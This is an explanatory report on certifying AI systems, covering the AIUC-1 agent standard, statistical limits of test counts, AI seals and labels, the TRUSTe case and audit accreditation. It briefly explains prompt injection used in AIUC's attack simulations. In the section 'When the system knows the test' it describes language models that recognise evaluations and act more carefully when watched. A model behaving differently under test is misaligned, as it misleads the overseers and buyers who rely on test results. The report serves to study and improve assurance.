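An AI agent can take actions, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, as well as answer questions. AIUC-1 is a standard for such agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has 51 requirements in six areas and 130 controls for meeting them, according to a guide for businesses by a writer at ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds an AIUC-1 certificate (Limebear, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*). Half of the controls are mandatory, and the rest depend on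 what the agent does.

| Area | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keeping one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | Having a third party test the agent's resistance to attacks |
| Safety | Testing for harmful answers before release |
| Reliability | Preventing invented answers and unsafe use of connected systems |
| Accountability | Planning for failures, and telling users that they are talking to AI |
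| Society | Preventing misuse for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm |

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first looks for gaps in its safeguards with AIUC, then fixes them. AIUC next attacks the agent with thousands of simulations based on real incidents. Many of these use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. An auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate, which is valid for 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter. Several firms carry out the audits, including Schellman, which audited the software company UiPath. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers to audit a company's policies and operational controls.

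AIUC tests the system that customers use, which is more direct than checking a developer's own test reports. But the two certified companies have published little about the results. The table draws on Limebear's guide, ElevenLabs' announcement and UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*.

| | ElevenLabs | UiPath |
|---|---|---|
| What AIUC-1 testing covered | Voice agents | Three products: IXP, Agents and Autopilot |
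| Number of tests | 5,835, in 14 risk categories | More than 2,000 |
| Number of failures | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Failures allowed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Role in developing the standard | Technical contributor | Founding technical contributor |

The number of tests shows how much effort went into looking for problems, but not how many were found. Limebear describes pass and fail rates for each risk category and a full report for the company, so those figures should exist and a customer can ask for them. The customer should also ask whose agent the certificate covers. Other companies build agents on ElevenLabs's platform and start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it got a separate certificate for its own agent in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests.

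### The link to insurance

ElevenLabs used its certificate to get an insurance policy for its voice agents. The policy can cover mistakes such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. Insurers need to estimate how often an agent will fail, and the tests supply data for that estimate.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests. It also works in insurance and gains from the policies that its certificates make possible. Whether this makes it strict or lenient depends largely on who pays for the losses. If AIUC pays, it loses money on the bad agents it certifies, so it has a good reason to test carefully. If it earns a commission on each policy while another insurer pays the claims, it gains from certifying more agents, at least until the insurer notices the losses. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says the cover comes from "leading insurers", which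 suggests that others carry at least some of the risk. ElevenLabs' announcement does not give the policy's size or exclusions, or explain how AIUC earns its money.

ElevenLabs and UiPath also helped develop the standard that they then met. Companies often contribute to standards because they know the technology, but they have little reason to propose a requirement that their own products would fail. TÜV AUSTRIA similarly helped write the TRUSTED AI catalogue and issues the certificates. In both schemes, published failure rates would let outsiders check how strict the tests are.

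### What 5,000 clean tests can show

In the best case, an agent passes every test. Suppose it gets through 5,000 without a failure, that the tests are independent of each other and that they are representative of real conversations. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails in a conversation. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − *p*)^5,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

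(1 − *p*)^5,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/5,000 = 0.06%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the failure rate were above 0.06%, the tests would very probably have produced at least one failure. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but this many tests can't establish that. A rate of 0.06% would mean 600 failures in a million conversations. ElevenLabs reports more than three million agents on its platform, so if each had one conversation a day, that rate would produce about 1,800 failures daily.

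With some failures in the tests, the bound is higher:

| Failures in 5,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Failures per million conversations at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.06% | 600 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 50 | 1% | 1.3% | 13,000 |

An announcement that mentions only "more than 5,000 tests" is compatible with any row of this table. The agent would have to pass about three million tests without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in a million conversations.

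Each risk also gets only a small share of the tests. If ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category would have about 417. Even if the system passed all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for a single risk, such as leaking personal data, would be about 0.7%.

Tests are often less independent than the formula assumes. If a tester writes 50 scenarios and rewords each of them 100 times, the agent may well pass every version of a scenario or fail every version. The 5,000 tests then provide little more evidence than 50 would, and the bound rises to about 6%.

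Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a system falls just short of its threshold and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer tests it up to 20 times, making small changes between tests, the chance of at least one lucky pass is about 64%. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass among the attempts in advance, which makes each attempt harder to pass. This works only if the certification body knows about every attempt.

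### Attacks and everyday conversations

AIUC-1's simulations are not representative of real conversations, and they aren't meant to be. The testers choose them to make the agent fail, so the 0.06% bound would not apply to ordinary use even if an agent passed them all. An invented comparison shows how misleading the results can be if a buyer reads them as a failure rate:

| Invented figures | Agent A | Agent B |
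|---|---|---|
| Fails when attacked | 2% | 0% |
| Fails in ordinary conversations | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fails overall, if one conversation in 1,000 is an attack | 0.1% | 1% |

In a test made up of attacks, agent B gets a perfect score and agent A does worse. In real use, agent B fails about ten times as often as agent A, perhaps because it relies on an outdated price list that no attacker would think to exploit.

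Testing on random conversations would not be enough either. With one attack in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about five attacks, far too few to learn how the agent handles them. Attackers can also keep trying, and even if an attack works only 0.06% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

Nessler and colleagues think that a chatbot's responses to typical first questions could be a basis for a certificate, because testers can draw a sample of such questions and measure the responses. But they doubt that a test can predict what a determined user will get out of the system. Users who dislike an answer rephrase the question until they get what they want, and this deliberate search can lead to answers that hardly ever appear in a random sample.

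Adversarial tests are still useful because they reveal weaknesses that the company can fix before a criminal finds them. If an agent can issue refunds, a single successful attack may cost more than thousands of wrong answers about opening times. A buyer needs the results of both kinds of test, reported separately.

### When the system knows the test

Nessler and colleagues advise against giving every applicant the same test questions as a way to make certificates comparable. Once a fixed test set has commercial importance, nobody can rule out that some of it will end up in training data, and the scores then partly reflect what the model has memorised. A scheme can safely publish how it draws its test cases, but the cases should be new.

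New cases do not solve the problem entirely. Some language models can recognise that they are being tested even when the questions are new, and in 2026 they sometimes mention it in their reasoning. A made-up company name or an unusually tempting opportunity to misbehave may be enough to reveal the test. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it is more careful when it suspects one, the results will make it look safer than it is. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests and emit less during them, but a language model's developer may not have intended such behaviour or even know about it.

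Suppose an agent passes all 5,000 tests but recognises 4,500 of them as tests. Only the other 500 give any information about its normal behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.06% to 0.6%. If it recognises all 5,000, they give no information about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The tester usually can't correct for this without knowing which tests the agent recognised.

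Testing the system that customers use, as AIUC does, removes some of the clues that it is being tested, but a scripted attack may still be recognisable as a test. Testers can also base their cases on real conversations. The operator can later compare the agent's failure rate in live conversations with its rate in the tests. If the live rate is much higher, the tests were too easy, unrepresentative or too recognisable as tests.

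### Who decides what is good enough

However accurate a test is, certification also needs a pass threshold, which standards rarely provide. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes openly setting an acceptable failure probability before testing begins, because the choice is a value judgement that testing cannot settle. It also recommends that regulators and developers decide together how much variation in the inputs a system must handle, such as different phrasing or sensor noise.

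Developers often have a large say in how their own systems are certified. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes how researchers assessed their own system for recognising emotions in faces, using a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute. The minimum accuracy was 60%, the system reached 68.19%, and the researchers concluded that it met the requirements for reliability and fairness. The system was wrong about nearly a third of the faces, which may be acceptable in a game but hardly in a job interview. The researchers also counted a rise in the system's confidence in its answers, from 27% to 78.7%, as an improvement. If the 78.7% is an average over the same test images, the system is now about ten percentage points more confident than its accuracy justifies.

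The researchers point out that an independent assessment would further validate the result, but an independent assessor using the same 60% threshold would also have passed the system.

TRUSTED AI asks developers to derive their thresholds from the business purpose, the law and a risk analysis, and auditors check whether those thresholds make sense. Winter and colleagues show why this check is needed with the example of a test for an illness that 100 out of 10,000 patients have. A model that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but useless, because it misses every sick patient. Auditors should therefore reject accuracy as the metric and check how many of the sick patients the model finds.

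Auditors can't settle every question this way. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss the same two definitions of fairness that Brackenfold had to choose between, one based on all applicants and the other on qualified applicants only. They think society and legislators should make that choice, but they require developers to choose a measure and a limit before testing.

ISO and IEC are preparing guidance for people who design such schemes. The German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), describes it as a "high-level framework and guidance" for developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. The working group combines ISO and IEC's committee on AI with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, and public comments closed on 3 November 2026. Common guidance could make schemes easier to compare, for example if they all described the intended use and the test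 sample in the same way. A high-level framework is unlikely to specify how many qualified women a hiring tool may overlook, so the supermarket chain would do well to set its own limit before asking Brackenfold for the results.

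## Assurance seals and labels

An assessment usually ends in a report that few customers will read. A seal or label shows the result as a picture but adds no evidence. A badge on Brackenfold's website looks the same whether an outsider spent a month testing the CV-ranking tool or Brackenfold filled in a form.

The Swiss Digital Initiative, which runs its own label, reports that a 2022 survey by the research institute RAND Europe, commissioned by Microsoft, found 36 voluntary initiatives for AI. Most were codes of conduct or labels and certifications. The Swiss Digital Initiative compares AI labels to those for energy and food. This slightly overstates what AI labels can show, because trustworthiness has no unit of measurement, unlike the electricity a fridge uses, which a laboratory can measure. The owner of an AI label first has to decide what to measure and how to combine the results.

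### Pass or fail, tiers and scores

Suppose an assessor scores three hiring tools out of 100 on each of four topics. One seal requires at least 60 on every topic. Another awards gold for an average of at least 80, silver for at least 70 and bronze for at least 60.

| Invented figures | Accuracy | Fairness | Security | Privacy | Average | Pass-or-fail seal | Tiered seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
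| Brackenfold | 95 | 61 | 90 | 90 | 84 | Pass | Gold |
| Vendor B | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | Pass | Bronze |
| Vendor C | 98 | 55 | 98 | 97 | 87 | Fail | Gold |

The pass-or-fail seal makes Brackenfold and vendor B look the same, although B only just passed everything. The tiered seal separates them but gives gold to vendor C, which has the worst score for fairness, and bronze to B, which has the best. If the supermarket chain is mainly worried about discrimination, it needs the scores in the fairness column, which neither seal shows.

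Tiers can also reflect the amount of checking rather than quality. SiteTrust, a small AI transparency scheme, charges $2,500 a year for its "Committed" tier, in which companies certify themselves annually, and $10,000 for "Verified", which adds a third-party audit. A company in the lower tier may be just as open as one in the higher tier, but no outsider has confirmed it.

A numerical score gives more detail. AIQA Global, a ratings company in Chicago, launched its AIQ score for organisations in April 2026. Shashoua (2026), in *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability*, explains that it runs from 0 to 200 and uses 250 data points, 50 in each of five areas:

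- strategic alignment
- oversight and accountability
- technical robustness
- responsible AI and compliance
- adaptability and education

The total can hide a serious weakness. If the five areas counted equally, a company could reach 120 with 24 points out of 40 in each, or with 30 in four of them and none in responsible AI and compliance. The average score is 100, as in an IQ test, and AIQA compares companies only within their own industry. If it sets the average separately for each industry, a company with 110 in a careless industry may manage AI worse than one with 90 in a careful industry. AIQA's founders say that the method is transparent and that anyone repeating a rating should get the same number. That would make the score consistent, but wouldn't show that companies with high scores have fewer failures.

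Shashoua also describes the Prosocial AI Index, a dashboard of 16 coloured cells, each pairing one of four questions about the system with one of four about its purpose and effects. Because the cells are separate, a good result in one can't hide a bad one in another. The reader has to decide which cells matter, though, and a colour still doesn't show how close a result was to the next colour.

AIQA added a seal for individual products on 5 November 2026. AIQA Global's announcement, *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026), presents the seal as something buyers can check for. The title suggests that the seal covers how a company manages the AI in a product, not how often the product is right.

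### What the owners of seals disclose

The US government's NTIA agreed with 23 attorneys general that certification programmes need to be open about how they evaluate. The Swiss Digital Trust Label, which covers digital services in general, is meant to be open with ordinary users. It describes each service in plain language under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Three newer or more specialised seals can be compared point by point from their owners' descriptions.

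| | Know Center seal | Nemko AI Trust Mark | AAM Ethical AI Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI tool, service, system or model | A product with AI in it, mainly how its maker develops it | A publisher's use of AI |
| Criteria | Public, in general terms | Public as seven headings with short explanations | Public, with the evidence required for each |
| Assessor | Know Center | Nemko | AAM |
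| Evidence | An assessment at the research or prototype stage, then the company's own monitoring | Documents and processes, without direct tests of the model | Documents and samples of AI-made content |
| Fee | Non-refundable, amount not disclosed | Not disclosed | Part of AAM membership for publishers |
| Validity | 24 months | Two years, with yearly checks | Reviewed every year |
| Public register | A web address for each seal, but no list mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

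In all three cases, the organisation that owns the scheme also carries out the assessment and awards the seal. It can therefore interpret its own criteria leniently without another body noticing.

Know Center is an AI research centre in Austria. It announced its seal in August 2026 and planned to present it on 8 September, along with the first project to qualify, according to APA-OTS's *Pressekonferenz* (2026). In June, Know Center (2026) called the mark a certification and itself an independent certification body. It now uses "Seal of Quality" and "qualifying body" instead.

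Under the rules in Know Center's *Trustworthy AI* (2026), Know Center assesses a system while it is still a research project or prototype. After that, the company monitors itself at set intervals and confirms to Know Center that it is doing so. It has to submit its monitoring plan but not the results, which it keeps for five years. If Brackenfold's prototype treated men and women alike and the finished tool did not, Brackenfold itself would have to detect the change.

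Know Center's criteria are broad and set no numerical limits. They include a sound understanding of bias, predictable behaviour in safety-critical systems and less dependence on large technology companies. The only entry under economic viability is an assertion that more autonomous processes raise productivity, which an applicant can neither meet nor fail. Know Center has discretion over the result. The guideline has no rule on whether Know Center, a research centre, may assess a system it helped to develop.

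Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, says on Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* page that the mark excludes direct tests of a model's accuracy, bias or explainability, though it is considering adding some. It also promises "independent verification that your AI systems meet the highest standards of safety", but a review of documents and processes can't show that they do. The seven headings match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Without tests, Nemko can judge only how an applicant tries to achieve these. Brackenfold could probably earn the mark, as it could an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, despite its tool's 15-point gap between qualified men and women.

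The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) is an American organisation that audits publishers. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* reports that AAM and its British counterpart formed a partnership on 29 October 2026 to promote ethical AI certification internationally. The *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* sets out the most specific of the three sets of criteria. For example, AAM asks to see the publisher's AI policy, its licences for AI-generated material and the job description of the person in charge of disclosure.

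A publisher must label a realistic image made from an AI prompt, however much a person edits it afterwards. Text needs a label only if AI generated all of it and people hardly revised or supervised it. A certified newspaper may therefore have AI draft an article, let an editor rework it and publish it without a label, as long as the newspaper discloses somewhere that it uses AI. This means the seal does not show that people wrote the unlabelled articles.

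AAM tells applicants what is missing, advises them on how to fix it and gives them time to do so. This is a sensible way to improve publishers, and nearly all of them might pass eventually without AAM being lenient. But the seal reveals little about which publishers were careful before they applied, and because AAM names only those that pass, outsiders can't see how many gave up. Since April 2026, AAM has included the certification in publishers' membership (Alliance for Audited Media, 2026). This is better than the usual payment arrangement because AAM doesn't depend on a separate fee for each seal, though it could still lose a member by refusing one. The first publisher to pass was a trade magazine, according to Alliance for Audited Media's *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification* (2026).

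### Narrow claims and whether anyone can verify them

Some marks cover only one aspect of trustworthiness. TermScout's *TrustMark™ AI* covers only the AI-related terms in a contract, such as what a supplier may do with a customer's data. Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies generative AI whose makers had permission to use the training data. Neither mark is evidence that a system gives correct answers. Still, a narrow claim is easier to interpret than a claim that a system is "trustworthy", provided the buyer notices how narrow it is.

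Other labels mark a book or another work as made by people, without AI. By March 2026 at least eight such labels were competing, from free logos to schemes that audit manuscripts. They are hard to compare unless each defines "without AI". An author may have used AI to check spelling, translate a source, suggest a plot or write whole chapters, and reasonable people disagree about which of these should count as using AI.

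Even with a clear definition, some claims are much harder to verify than others.

| Claim | What an assessor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The contract limits how the supplier uses customers' data | The contract | Whether the supplier keeps to it |
| The company had permission to use its training data | Licences, data records and payments | Whether it also used data that it did not list |
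| The author wrote the book without AI | Drafts, version history and an interview with the author | Whether the author retyped or reworded AI text |

The first claim is about a document that the assessor can read in full. The other two are partly claims that something did not happen. An assessor can verify every licence the company provides and still miss a dataset that the company left out. Access to the training computers and their logs would help, because the company would then have to falsify records as well as leave the dataset off its list. A finished book may contain no trace of how it was written, so the assessor has to rely on the drafts, which a determined cheat can fake.

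Detection software only partly solves this problem. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 manuscripts, and the software flags 80% of those but also 5% of the 900 that people wrote. If a scheme rejects everything flagged, it will accept 875 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 20, or about 2%, compared with 10% under a free logo that all 1,000 authors display. But the scheme will also reject 45 honest authors, more than a third of the 125 rejections. Letting them appeal by submitting their drafts could make the label fairer, but also more expensive.

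### More seals, less trustworthy sites

The best-documented failure of a web seal is that of TRUSTe's privacy seal. TRUSTe, founded in 1996, sold seals to websites for up to $7,000 a year, according to Datamation. Microsoft and eBay displayed them. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

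To learn this, Edelman used data on how sites actually behaved from a company called SiteAdvisor. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), an earlier version of the study, describes the data. SiteAdvisor's automated systems visited websites and entered a different email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed. They also installed every program they found on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

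Edelman then compared these results with TRUSTe's list of members for more than 500,000 sites that a large internet provider had reported as popular. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. About 95% of certified sites were fine by this measure, but seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious.

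By Bayes' rule, the two percentages imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to hold TRUSTe's seal. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. Simple pages with no forms or downloads could otherwise have skewed the comparison, because they have few ways to send spam or spyware and their owners have little reason to buy a privacy seal. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and was slight evidence that a site was trustworthy.

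### Why bad sites wanted the seal

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which a certifier that doesn't check carefully disproportionately attracts the applicants it should refuse. In an invented example, a seal costs $7,000 a year. A well-known shop would gain only $5,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop, while an unknown site that collects email addresses for spammers would gain $20,000. If both can pass, only the unknown site buys the seal. Unlike education in Spence's model, TRUSTe's seal cost good and bad applicants about the same, and the bad ones may have had more to gain.

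TRUSTe's seal was not very hard to get. At first, a site needed only a privacy policy, whatever its contents. American law already required some of what TRUSTe later added, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. One site on TRUSTe's list, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could flood people with email without breaking the policy.

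TRUSTe relied heavily on complaints and on sites' own declarations. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and found that, by TRUSTe's own reports, none had led to a required change, an on-site audit or the loss of a seal. TRUSTe took payment from the sites it certified, so stricter rules would have reduced its income, at least in the short term.

Such a seal can survive for years, even though no site would pay for it if all visitors knew it was worthless. Edelman suggests two reasons for this. Some people learn slowly, and continue to trust a seal because its first holders were reputable. Others never learn, and if there are enough of them the seal remains profitable.

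TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first published them. It replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it passed. It also said complaints had led it to expel the company Gratis Internet, which conflicts with Edelman's reading of its reports. One of the four bad sites he named had never been certified, but was on TRUSTe's customer list because of a database error. TRUSTe added that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

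Harsh judgements alone can't explain the result, because they would raise the figures for both certified and uncertified sites unless they fell more heavily on certified ones. TRUSTe's point about privacy is better. SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe promised that a site told people how it used their data and kept to its policy. A site could do both and still behave badly. Most visitors were unlikely to know this, so the seal misled them even where TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly.

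### The annual reviews that never happened

TRUSTe also told the public that it recertified its members every year. In a complaint announced in November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also concerned descriptions of TRUSTe as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

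TRUSTe settled for $200,000 (The Register, *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges*, 2014). The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March, and it prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status. TRUSTe must also send the FTC a detailed account each year of how it recertifies children's websites, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company* (2014). Edelman notes that in 1999 the FTC had endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

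Edelman showed that TRUSTe was giving seals to untrustworthy sites, while the FTC alleged that it often failed to review sites again after certifying them. These are separate problems, because stricter initial assessments would not have prevented the skipped reviews, and timely reviews against weak criteria would still have renewed the seals of sites like Maxmoolah.

| Problem | Feature that would counter it | How newer seals compare |
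|---|---|---|
| Bad sites could pass | Tests of what the product does, against limits stricter than the law | Nemko does not test the model; AAM samples published content |
| Outsiders could not see how strict the certifier was | Published numbers of applicants, refusals and withdrawals | AAM names only those that pass |
| Complaints had little effect | A separate body that decides on complaints and publishes the outcomes | Know Center itself decides whether to revoke its seal |
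| The certifier skipped reviews | A seal that expires automatically, and a register with the date of the last review | Know Center's expires after 24 months; AAM has a public list |

Automatic expiry is the simplest of these. The certifier can host the seal's image on its own server, show the date of the last review beside it, and program the image to disappear after a year. With more than 1,000 missed reviews, more than 1,000 seals would then have disappeared, and the paying customers would have complained at once. A dishonest certifier could still change the date without looking at the site, so the register should also link to a short report on what the reviewer examined.

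Tests of behaviour are more expensive, but they would have done most to keep out the sites in Edelman's study. SiteAdvisor's method shows that a certifier could have automated much of the work. Another advantage was that website owners didn't know which email address belonged to a tester. Brackenfold's customers could run a similar test, with the agreement of an employer that uses the tool, by submitting pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex.

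TRUSTe's parent company, now called TrustArc, has extended the seal to AI. Its *Responsible AI Certification* has seven pillars, including fairness, safety and reliability, and TrustArc promises an annual review. It also gives applicants a list of gaps, advice on closing them and document templates. TrustArc advertises more than 10,000 certifications under the TRUSTe name but doesn't specify how many are for AI. Successful applicants receive a letter of attestation as well as the seal, and a buyer can ask to see the letter and the date of the latest review.

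## Who checks the auditors

TRUSTe skipped reviews for years, and visitors who saw its seal had no way to know. Accreditation partly guards against this for management certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body checks whether a certification body is competent and impartial, and other accreditation bodies check the accreditation body.

### The chain above a certificate

If Brackenfold got an accredited certificate for the way it manages its CV-ranking tool, the chain might look like this:

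| Who is checked | By whom | Against which standard |
|---|---|---|
| Brackenfold | A certification body, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certification body | An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| The accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The last row is the basis of an international recognition agreement, under which accreditation bodies accept each other's work. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and a sister organisation for laboratories ran such agreements. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) reports that a single non-profit, registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026. Existing accreditations remain valid. Under the principle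 that UKAS sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", a German customer can rely on a British accreditation without investigating UKAS.

UKAS inspects the certification body, not Brackenfold. Part of the inspection is a review of documents. India's accreditation board, NABCB, publishes its form for this, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which requires a certification body to show where its procedures deal with each clause of the two standards. Assessors also watch auditors at work, as UKAS did in Britain, the United States, China and India during its pilot for AI. In a witnessed audit, however, the auditors know they are being watched and may be more careful than usual.

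The first accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 came nine months or more after the standard's publication in December 2023.

| Date | Certification body | Accreditation body |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2024 (announced) | Schellman | ANAB, United States |
| 9 December 2024 (announced) | BSI | RvA, Netherlands |
| 17 November 2025 (announced) | BSI | UKAS, United Kingdom |
| 14 January 2026 (took effect) | TÜV Rheinland Japan | ISMS-AC, Japan |

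Schellman (2024) claims to be the first certification body that ANAB accredited, not the first in the world. The other dates come from BSI (2024), BSI (2025) and TÜV Rheinland (2026). UKAS says BSI's accreditation was the first it granted for AI management systems. In September 2025, six other certification bodies were close to finishing the UKAS pilot, and 12 more were applying.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which contains the requirements specific to auditing AI management, in July 2025. AWS had already announced its certificate in November 2024, and Microsoft had got one for Copilot in March 2025. Their auditors may have been just as good as later ones, but no accreditation body could have checked them against the final rules at the time.

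### Recognising an accredited certificate

A buyer can usually tell from the certificate and a few minutes on the web:

1. The certificate should carry the symbol of an accreditation body, such as UKAS or ANAB, as well as the certification body's own logo. The letters "ISO" prove nothing, because ISO does not accredit or certify anyone.
2. The accreditation body's website should list the certification body, and list it for ISO/IEC 42001. A body that has accreditation for quality management may not have it for AI. In Britain, DSIT points buyers to CertCheck, a UKAS service for finding accredited certification bodies.
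3. The accreditation body should belong to the international agreement. The old IAF mark is still good evidence of this during the changeover.

Some official-looking details on a certificate don't show whether the certifier is accredited. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certificate must name the version of the company's statement of applicability and state that the certificate does not authorise the company to label its products. An unaccredited certifier can copy both. It can also claim, perhaps truthfully, to follow ISO/IEC 42006 without anyone having checked.

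A certificate can still be useful without accreditation. The Austrian TRUSTED AI scheme is not accredited, but its auditors found serious errors in how developers tested their systems. Without accreditation, the buyer has to find out more about the certifier.

### Competence, time and access

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), better known by its number, ISO/IEC 42006, sets minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs:

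- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of experience with AI;
- 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three complete audits of management systems, in the past five years.

These requirements are modest. The year of AI experience only has to be "related to AI systems", so it might be a year of writing AI policies. Three days of training is not much for someone who will judge whether Brackenfold tests its tool properly. But the team as a whole must know the technology and the client's industry, and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. If Brackenfold's tool had rejected hundreds of qualified women, for example, the auditors should be able to work out whether the failure was in the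 risk assessment, the testing or the release approval.

The leader of an audit team normally needs experience under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few such people existed, ISO/IEC allow three information security audits to count instead during a transition period that can last until the end of 2027. Until then, some teams may have a leader with little experience of AI audits.

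Competent auditors also need enough time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to work out how long each audit should take, based on the client's size, complexity and risks, and to record its reasons. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a method for calculating the time, and a certification body can't reduce the total by dividing the work among several people. If auditors find nonconformities, they get extra time to evaluate the corrections. The time available limits the size of the sample, and a small sample can easily miss a few versions that Brackenfold never tested for bias.

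The client may also refuse to show something, such as its source code or raw data. The certification body must then decide whether it can still do an adequate audit. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead. This rule is stricter than many auditors of AI are used to. According to DSIT, firms that assess AI often struggle to get information because their clients want to protect trade secrets or don't see the risks. Some clients also worry about handing over too much, since they don't know what an auditor needs. Britain's AI Security Institute tried one technical solution with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, a secure environment in which outsiders can evaluate a model without taking anything away.

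### Rules on impartiality

A certification body that advises a client and then audits it is reviewing its own work, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certification bodies from consulting on management systems. If an individual auditor has advised a company, the usual remedy is a two-year wait before that person may audit it. A certification body may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant, and if a consultant makes such a claim about the certification body, it must object.

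ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban for AI by also forbidding a certification body to advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on information security, data protection or risk management, or to carry out their internal audits under another name. The body may teach public courses if they contain only general information. During an audit, it may point out that Brackenfold's bias testing could be better, but may not recommend a specific solution. TrustArc gives advice and document templates to applicants for its AI seal, but could not do the same for companies that it certified under ISO/IEC 42001.

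Under these rules, the client still chooses and pays the certification body, which is the most obvious conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 17021-1, as reproduced in NABCB's form, lists finances and contracts among the threats to impartiality and requires a certification body to demonstrate that they don't compromise its judgement.

ISO/IEC nevertheless count such a certification body as a third party. In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve the term for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess. By that definition, second parties issue nearly every certificate in this field.

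Suppose a certification body doubts that a client deserves to pass, but charges that client £10,000 a year, or £30,000 over the three years of a certificate. If it passed a company that should have failed and was found out, it would lose its accreditation, at a cost of £2 million. A certifier that cared only about money would pass the client if the chance of discovery were below 1.5%, because the expected loss would then be less than £30,000. Most auditors have professional pride and are not so calculating. But the example suggests that the chance of discovery matters as much as the penalty, and few people ever repeat an audit to check the result.

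Accreditation bodies also charge the organisations they assess, so they face a milder form of the same conflict of interest. In the EU, for example, it is milder partly because the law allows only one national accreditation body per member state, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

### An experiment with 473 factories

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories that could pollute heavily needed an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the results to the regulator.

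The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

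The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers had independent measurements taken there too. Auditors reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

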